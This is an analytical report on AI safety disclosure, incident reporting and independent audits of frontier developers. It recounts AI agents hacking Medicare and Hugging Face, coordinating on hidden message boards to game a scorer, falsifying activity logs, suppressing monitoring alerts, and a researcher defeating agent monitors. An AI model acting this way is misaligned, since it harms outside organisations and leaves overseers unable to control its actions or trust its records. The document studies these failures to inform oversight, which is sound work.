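Companies have sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models. Google described the March release as experimental. xAI took about six weeks to publish a report on Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Since SB 53 took effect, a large developer that fails to publish a report risks breaking the law as well as damaging its reputation.

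### Has OpenAI broken SB 53?

The first disputes under SB 53 have been about whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first allegation in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. Midas interpreted the company's framework as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI appeared not to have them in place.

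In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. In July, safety experts again questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

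Midas made a simpler allegation in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet legal requirements, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but none of the reports on them included a tier.

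OpenAI had assessed these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which Midas says includes no assessment of loss of control. The company told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer one explained how its practices matched specific regulations.

No authority has publicly found a breach in either case. In February the California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

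Publication clearly helped Midas, which discovered that the tiers were missing by reading OpenAI's documents. But a reader can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately and left them out of its reports, or never assigned them at all. Nor can a reader judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. An auditor with access to the test records could answer the first question and might make progress on the second. The Attorney General and the courts, not auditors or readers, decide what an ambiguous promise legally required.

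### How long outsiders waited to hear

Incidents test a company's openness more than routine reports do, because the company has bad news to deliver. The best-documented delay began on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. After a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the agent hacked in and read non-public files.

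Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and he told the public the following week.

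OpenAI said in its email that the agent had also created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information about the incident travelled slowly even though the damage was small.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident up to 55 days after the breach and at least 29 days before the email arrived. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributes the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

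A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If a limit like Illinois's 72 hours had run from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, the email would have been due by 15 August, 58 days after the agent got in. To shorten the earlier part, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely. The company seems to agree, because in August it asked California to require developers to monitor models for this kind of conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

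The public might also have heard later if the two organisations had settled the matter between themselves, since an organisation that has been hacked may want to avoid publicity as much as the developer does. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six incident reports, none of them about the Medicare breach. Under the policy, incidents that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", which gives those organisations time to fix their security. Two days later, when Services Australia had already taken the portal offline, its head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement".

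OpenAI later apologised. Albanese's government reviewed how Australia handles such incidents but has published the review's 18 recommendations without its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18, but the one on incident reports is only to "consider" making them compulsory and setting a deadline.

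A developer that knows too little about its own systems can publish everything it knows and still leave the public uninformed. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. It took longer to notice what its agents had done than to report it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Its biological filters had also been off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

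### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and that its testing created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

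Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but there is a dispute over what the company knew beforehand and what it told people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

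The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and any such total depends on what counts as an incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) cites an Axios report that the company was investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Attorneys general from several states demanded information from OpenAI in August, and Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in October. Officials who can compel answers may learn much more than people who read what a company publishes.

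Bonta's complaint criticises OpenAI for a lack of transparency, but it also uses the company's candour against it by citing its October report that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that they can avoid giving the state evidence by publishing vague reports. That would be risky, because the suit also attacks statements the state considers misleading. Still, the possibility of a lawsuit increases the harm a developer can suffer from publishing bad news, and such harm is one reason companies stay silent in economists' models of voluntary disclosure. American aviation authorities deal with this problem by limiting penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

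The direct penalties might be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000. The court might count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

### What outside readers have caught

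Readers are good at spotting errors that are visible on the page. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of how often its models deceived users about coding tasks. GPT-5's rate was labelled 50 per cent, but its bar was shorter than an older model's, which was labelled 47.4 per cent. Viewers noticed almost immediately, and chief executive Sam Altman admitted the mistake. The correct figure was 16.5 per cent. If the company had drawn the chart correctly but miscounted the deceptive answers, viewers could not have detected the error from the chart.

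Public comparison can also get companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked developers to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 published something new. Some companies later stopped disclosing information they had once revealed, so the effect didn't last for all of them.

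Some evidence suggests that publicity also makes developers more careful. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. It has also tightened its testing environments and, in September, called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. But a company might do all this after a frightening failure even if nobody outside had heard about it. To separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the failure, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose failures became public with those whose failures didn't. Frontier AI has too few companies for that, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

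### Restaurants, employers, mines and surgeons

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows showing a grade of A, B or C from the latest health inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), using differences in when the county's cities made display compulsory. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Revenue rose by about 6 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

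The hospital result hasn't held up, though for years this was a favourite example of disclosure that saved people from harm. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of safety, because an inspector who is reluctant to deny a restaurant an A can add a point even if the kitchen is no cleaner.

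Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) offers stronger evidence. In 2009 the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff of roughly $40,000. Employers fined slightly more than the cutoff are probably much like those fined slightly less, except that only the first group gets press releases, so Johnson compared what happened around the two groups. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell as well. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

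Publication can have an effect even when the information isn't new. In 2010, the US Congress required mine owners registered with the financial regulator to include mine inspectors' findings in their financial reports. The inspectors were already posting these findings on a government website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Citations for safety violations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by about 13 per cent, compared with the other mines. The mines also became slightly less productive.

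An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, owned by a listed company, killed 29 people three months before Congress passed the law. Other listed owners in the mine study might therefore have become more careful because of the disaster rather than the law. But Christensen and colleagues also found that share prices and investment funds responded to the new filings, which suggests that investors hadn't been paying attention to the website. A safety report probably has more effect when someone with power over the company reads it.

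In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates after heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Surgeons and hospitals seem to have responded by avoiding risky patients, whose deaths would have harmed their ratings. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, compared elderly patients in those states with elderly patients elsewhere. The patients who had bypasses in the two states became a healthier group on average. Their hospital costs in the year before the operation, which the researchers used as a measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states.

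Patients got better at finding suitable hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and sicker patients fared worse, at least in the first few years. Hospitals also supplied the information that the states used to adjust the death rates, so a hospital could lower its adjusted rate by recording more illnesses in its patients. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 per cent in 1989 to 17.4 per cent in 1991. Patients can't have become that much sicker in two years, although more careful record-keeping may explain some of the increase.

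### Who does the measuring

The studies by Johnson and Christensen both found fewer injuries, and in both the published information came from government inspectors. The employer or mine owner could respond by improving safety or by hiding problems from the inspector, but it couldn't write the inspector's findings itself. The table compares the sources of information.

| Published information | Who produced it | How to look better without being safer |
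|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades (Jin and Leslie) | County health inspectors | Persuade the inspector to round up |
| Press releases on fines (Johnson) | Federal workplace inspectors | Hide hazards during visits |
| Mine records in financial reports (Christensen and colleagues) | Federal mine inspectors | Hide hazards during visits |
| Surgeons' death rates (Dranove and colleagues) | State officials, using hospitals' patient data | Refuse risky patients; record more illnesses |
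| Developers' model reports | The developer | Choose easier tests; omit results; define the risk narrowly |

America's Toxics Release Inventory is a closer match for AI reports. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to estimate how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes their figures. Reported releases fell substantially, and the programme became a model for other disclosure laws. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the figures with readings from government air monitors. They found that for some chemicals the air hadn't improved as much as the factories' reports implied. The first digits of the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid also followed an unusual pattern, which can be a sign that people have guessed or invented numbers.

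De Marchi and Hamilton could run this check because there were air monitors that the factories didn't own. Outsiders can check parts of an AI developer's record in a similar way. Hugging Face and Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account of an attack with their own server logs, and anyone can try dangerous requests on a public product. But outsiders have no such way to check tests before release, models used only inside the company, or decisions about whether to delay a launch.

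A developer that must publish every test result can improve its record by running fewer difficult tests, just as a surgeon could improve a death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A law that names the required tests makes this harder, but the developer would still decide how thoroughly to run them. A weak attempt to make a model help with a cyberattack gives a reassuring result, and readers may not have enough detail to tell that the attempt was weak.

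Johnson's estimate is also hard to apply to an industry with so few companies. A press release about one employer worked mainly by alarming its neighbours, and each of OSHA's 210 inspections covered only one workplace out of millions. A government could inspect every frontier developer each year for a small fraction of what OSHA spends on visits, so it has less need to substitute publicity for inspection.

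The evidence from mines and workplaces supports publishing what an inspector finds, but it bears much less on reports that companies write themselves. OpenAI has partly accepted this distinction. When it gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems in November, it said that public reports from independent assessors could give people "a clearer view" of how developers manage risk, according to ITPro. A legislature that wants publicity to work on AI developers as it worked on mine owners would first have to send someone to inspect them. The inspector could be a public official, so the evidence doesn't by itself favour private auditors.

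## What outside assessors have found at AI developers

Public officials and private groups such as METR and SecureBio already inspect some frontier models. Their work can be graded by which of four steps it reaches: an assessor finds a problem, the developer fixes it, managers change a release decision, and fewer people come to harm. Evidence is scarcer for the later steps.

### Government tests

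In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* says the results showed significant shortcomings in both areas it discusses, biological capabilities and safeguards. With research software, the model could match human experts on some biology tasks. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most attempts. The institutes published these results about four weeks after the release, so customers were already using the model when they learned how weak its safeguards were.

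In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described fixes they had made as a result of the institutes' later work. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser and other software for its user, and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

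The British institute examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using unreleased prototypes and versions of the models that don't refuse dangerous requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of problems. OpenAI said it responded to some by changing its software, filters and the way it enforces its rules. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its filters. Anthropic said one weakness they found was serious enough that it redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the fault.

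These are the clearest cases of outsiders getting something fixed. The testers worked with the companies' engineers for months, which probably helped. But the evidence that the fixes were made, and that they worked, comes mainly from the companies themselves.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR has checked several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for the review.

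METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access, and found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests had missed. METR suspected there might be more, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer would not have before release.

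METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its researchers' work. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based the claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 1 per cent had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49 per cent.

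Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic had published this and said that, after it contacted the five, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion, based on METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field of research. By the time METR published the review in May, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's argument nor the review covered.

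METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

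### Biological risk at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR said it lacked the expertise to judge risks from biological and chemical weapons, so it did not review those sections of Anthropic's report. SecureBio specialises in these risks, and its pilot review of an Anthropic risk report describes an arrangement in which an assessor sees all the non-public data behind the company's rating, asks follow-up questions and then publishes conclusions.

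*Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends this arrangement for every major model. Anthropic had outsiders check a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but has not disclosed a similar check for chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio's pilot is therefore better evidence that a company can share such data than that it will keep doing so.

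SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It asks for a version close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters. It keeps some of its questions secret from everyone outside the organisation. Developers receive only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to target individual questions.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 records of what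 individual agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal prototype that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible.

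They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the test's answers, as many people had assumed. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject them for not solving the problems as instructed. Securing the answers better would not have removed this motive. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more, since most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one by accident.

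The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of their records. Every falsification the investigators found was a small experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An agent may be able to alter the activity log that an auditor relies on.

The investigators learned much more because they pointed out gaps in the first records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's staff had selected those records, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection had written well over 95 per cent of the messages. If missing agents had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have had no author in the collection.

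The investigators couldn't read everything, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the material, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, including leaving out a large amount of data. It also tended to interpret events from the attacking agents' point of view, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

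### OpenAI's own account

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the 91-page outside report published the same day. OpenAI's report covered the whole episode, including the company's failure to notice the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. An internal alert followed on 19 July. The company admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

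METR and Redwood didn't check any of this. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The public can therefore read outside researchers' conclusions about what the agents did, and OpenAI's own account of how its staff and safeguards performed.

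Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The investigators partly filled this gap by reporting that the agents had been told to use only one specified method, and that using any other would count as a fail. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a conference on 5 August, but the investigators added the number of agents, the motive and much of the detail. OpenAI acknowledges that their work informed its own analysis, so its report might have been less complete without them.

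OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and isolated its tests more securely, though the attack alone may explain both changes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

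### Tests that caused harm

Outside testing has also gone wrong. ITPro named Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A hacking test has to be sealed off from the internet, and a mistake by the firm setting it up can expose organisations outside the test.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations in this way. According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found the breaches only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. If that count is right, an auditor who read 1,000 of those cases at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of picking one of the three breaches. But the internet connection was open every time, so an auditor who checked the test setup could have found the fault from a single case. Anthropic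 said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

Agents have also behaved in unsanctioned ways during government cyber testing, according to an incident report by the UK institute. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

Any benefit from outside hacking tests must be weighed against the accidents they cause, and someone should inspect the testers' equipment as well as the developer's. Outside testers are not necessarily more dangerous than developers, since the attacks on Hugging Face and on Australia's Medicare portal both began in tests that OpenAI ran itself.

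### Failures that outsiders didn't prevent

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study, conducted only months before the Hugging Face attack, of AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents facing hard tasks often broke the limits set for them and acted deceptively. It published this in May, the month in which OpenAI's agents began using unsanctioned message boards. In July, agents given impossible tasks behaved much as METR had described, on a far larger scale.

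METR had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Copies of that model made up only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest came from the internal prototype, which a test of the product would not have covered.

METR was reviewing other parts of Anthropic's safety case while the company's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms. After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a model to search the contractors' conversations for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

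That is reassuring, but the company did the check itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the August report that disclosed the gap. thezvi notes that the Trust has not done so, and thinks it should next time.

It would be unfair to blame METR for missing a fault in filters that nobody asked it to examine. These failures are better evidence of narrow assessments than of incompetent assessors. A broader audit might have caught the faults, but no frontier developer is known to have had one.

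### How far the evidence goes

Nine of these assessments identified a specific problem. For each, the table shows what the outside assessors could see and whether the assessment led to any fixes. It omits SecureBio's work, which illustrates access and methods more than a particular finding, and METR's 2025 pilot, which mostly confirmed Anthropic's view.

| Outside assessment | Access | Fixed because of it? |
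|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (UK and US institutes) | Model before release | Not established |
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | Early access, then the released product | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK institute) | Prototypes and versions that don't refuse | Some problems, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's safeguards (both institutes) | Early versions of its filters | Yes, according to Anthropic |
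| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (METR) | Unredacted report and other materials | Revision expected |
| Opus 4.6 research automation report (METR) | Survey questions and private correspondence | Correction expected |
| Anthropic's agent monitoring (METR) | Several weeks with internal systems | Not established |
| Agents at four developers (METR) | Companies' internal use of agents | Not established |
| Hugging Face attack (METR and Redwood) | Messages, agents' records and staff | Repairs followed, but the attack itself may explain them |

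Nine cases therefore reach the first step of the ladder. Three of them clearly reach the second, and all three involved government testers. Two more would reach the second step if Anthropic made the changes METR expected, though those changes were to documents, not safeguards.

No case clearly reaches the third step. OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily, but it released so little of its evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether the order was based on testing.

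No one has shown that an outside assessment reduced harm. Criminals could have used the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent to hurt users, so fixing them probably made people safer. Estimating how much safer would require knowing whether a criminal would have found the same flaws before OpenAI did.

### Why nobody can calculate an average effect

A third of the outside assessments in the table led to a fix, but the rate for outside assessments in general may be lower. Every developer in the table agreed to take part, and companies that invite outsiders in may be more willing to fix the problems assessors find.

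The published cases may also be unrepresentative. Suppose, as an invented example, that outsiders carry out 40 assessments and ten lead to a fix, a success rate of 25 per cent. If the public hears about eight of those ten and only 12 of the other 30, the rate will appear to be 40 per cent. If companies are embarrassed by the problems, and the public hears about only four of the ten but 24 of the other 30, it will appear to be 14 per cent. Nobody can correct for this bias because the real number of unpublished assessments is unknown.

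There is also no comparison group. A simple comparison of developers would show more known accidents at those that had been investigated, partly because an accident can prompt an investigation. OpenAI, for example, called in METR and Redwood because its agents had attacked another company. Outsiders also uncover problems that would otherwise stay hidden, which makes an inspected company look worse than one that nobody has examined.

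A fairer comparison might be possible inside one company. A developer with 200 test environments could choose 100 at random for outside inspection before use, then count the faults and escapes in both groups. This would show whether inspection makes tests safer, but not whether auditing the whole company improves its release decisions.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026 should at least make selective publication easier to notice. The company announced the projects before any results were out, so readers will know if a report never appears. ITPro lists what each organisation will examine. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.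 Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are being trained.

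## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

A developer can influence an outside assessor by choosing who does the work, paying for it, limiting what the assessor sees and controlling what the assessor publishes. An assessor free of one of these pressures may still face the others. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the company gives it access.

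### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors are chosen and paid comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with that regulator, in which some plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

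Under the old system, auditors needed scientific qualifications and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor whose report proved inaccurate could lose its certificate. But a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the usual cost of three visits and laboratory analysis of the samples, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

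All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and the researchers picked half of them at random for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew there was a 20 per cent chance of such a check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

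Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system made false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

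The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions the most.

The experiment can't show which of the four features caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year, but they didn't vary pay at random. The Gujarat results also don't show whether random assignment would work without repeat checks, or whether a central fund would help if plants still chose their auditors. This makes the results hard to apply for legislators, who may want to adopt only one or two of the features. In Illinois, for example, developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and the law includes no programme of repeat checks.

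Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. The agency in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants in the same places a couple of weeks later. A second team at an AI developer could rerun a sample of tests, or confirm from the logs which version of a model the company had tested. But two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model is close to automating research. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to guess its conclusion.

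### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

An auditor who never lies can still tell readers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that measures quality perfectly, has no competitors and wants only profit. It announces its fee and what it will reveal, and sellers then decide whether to buy a certificate. Lizzeri showed that this certifier earns the most by revealing as little as possible.

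Suppose developers' safeguards are worth anything from 0 to 100 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and the certifier offers to publish a developer's exact value for a fee of 25. Developers whose safeguards are worth 50 or more would buy. The rest would average 25, so customers would expect a value of 25 from any developer without a certificate. A developer at exactly 50 would therefore end up with 25 whether or not it paid the fee. Half the developers would pay, so the certifier would earn 12.5 per developer in the market, and no other fee would earn it more.

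Now suppose that the certifier gives the same certificate to every developer that pays. If customers assume that a developer without one has the worst safeguards, a certificate raises a developer's value from 0 to 50, the average for all developers, so each would pay almost 50. The certifier would earn nearly four times as much as before, and customers would learn nothing about which safeguards were better. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would refuse those and give all the others the same certificate.

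Competition can lead certifiers to reveal more, because the best developers can take their business to one that does. In Lizzeri's model, competing certifiers can end up revealing everything. Scholl instead expects AI verifiers to compete by being lenient. The predictions differ partly because the customers in Lizzeri's model understand what each certificate means and won't pay more for an uninformative one. A developer that needs a certificate to satisfy the law may buy an uninformative one anyway, much as banks bought credit ratings that brought regulatory benefits.

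Lizzeri's result doesn't apply directly to METR, which is a non-profit. But a law requiring audits would probably attract profit-seeking firms, so it should specify what they must publish. Otherwise they may find it most profitable to report only that a company passed.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and said outsiders would get "employee-like access" to internal systems.

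Developers previously kept more control. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, beginning with GPT-4, outside teams used their own methods to test early versions of a model. These tests covered the model's capabilities but not the company's behavior. When METR studied agents at four developers early in 2026, it wrote the public report itself, but the companies decided what non-public information it could include.

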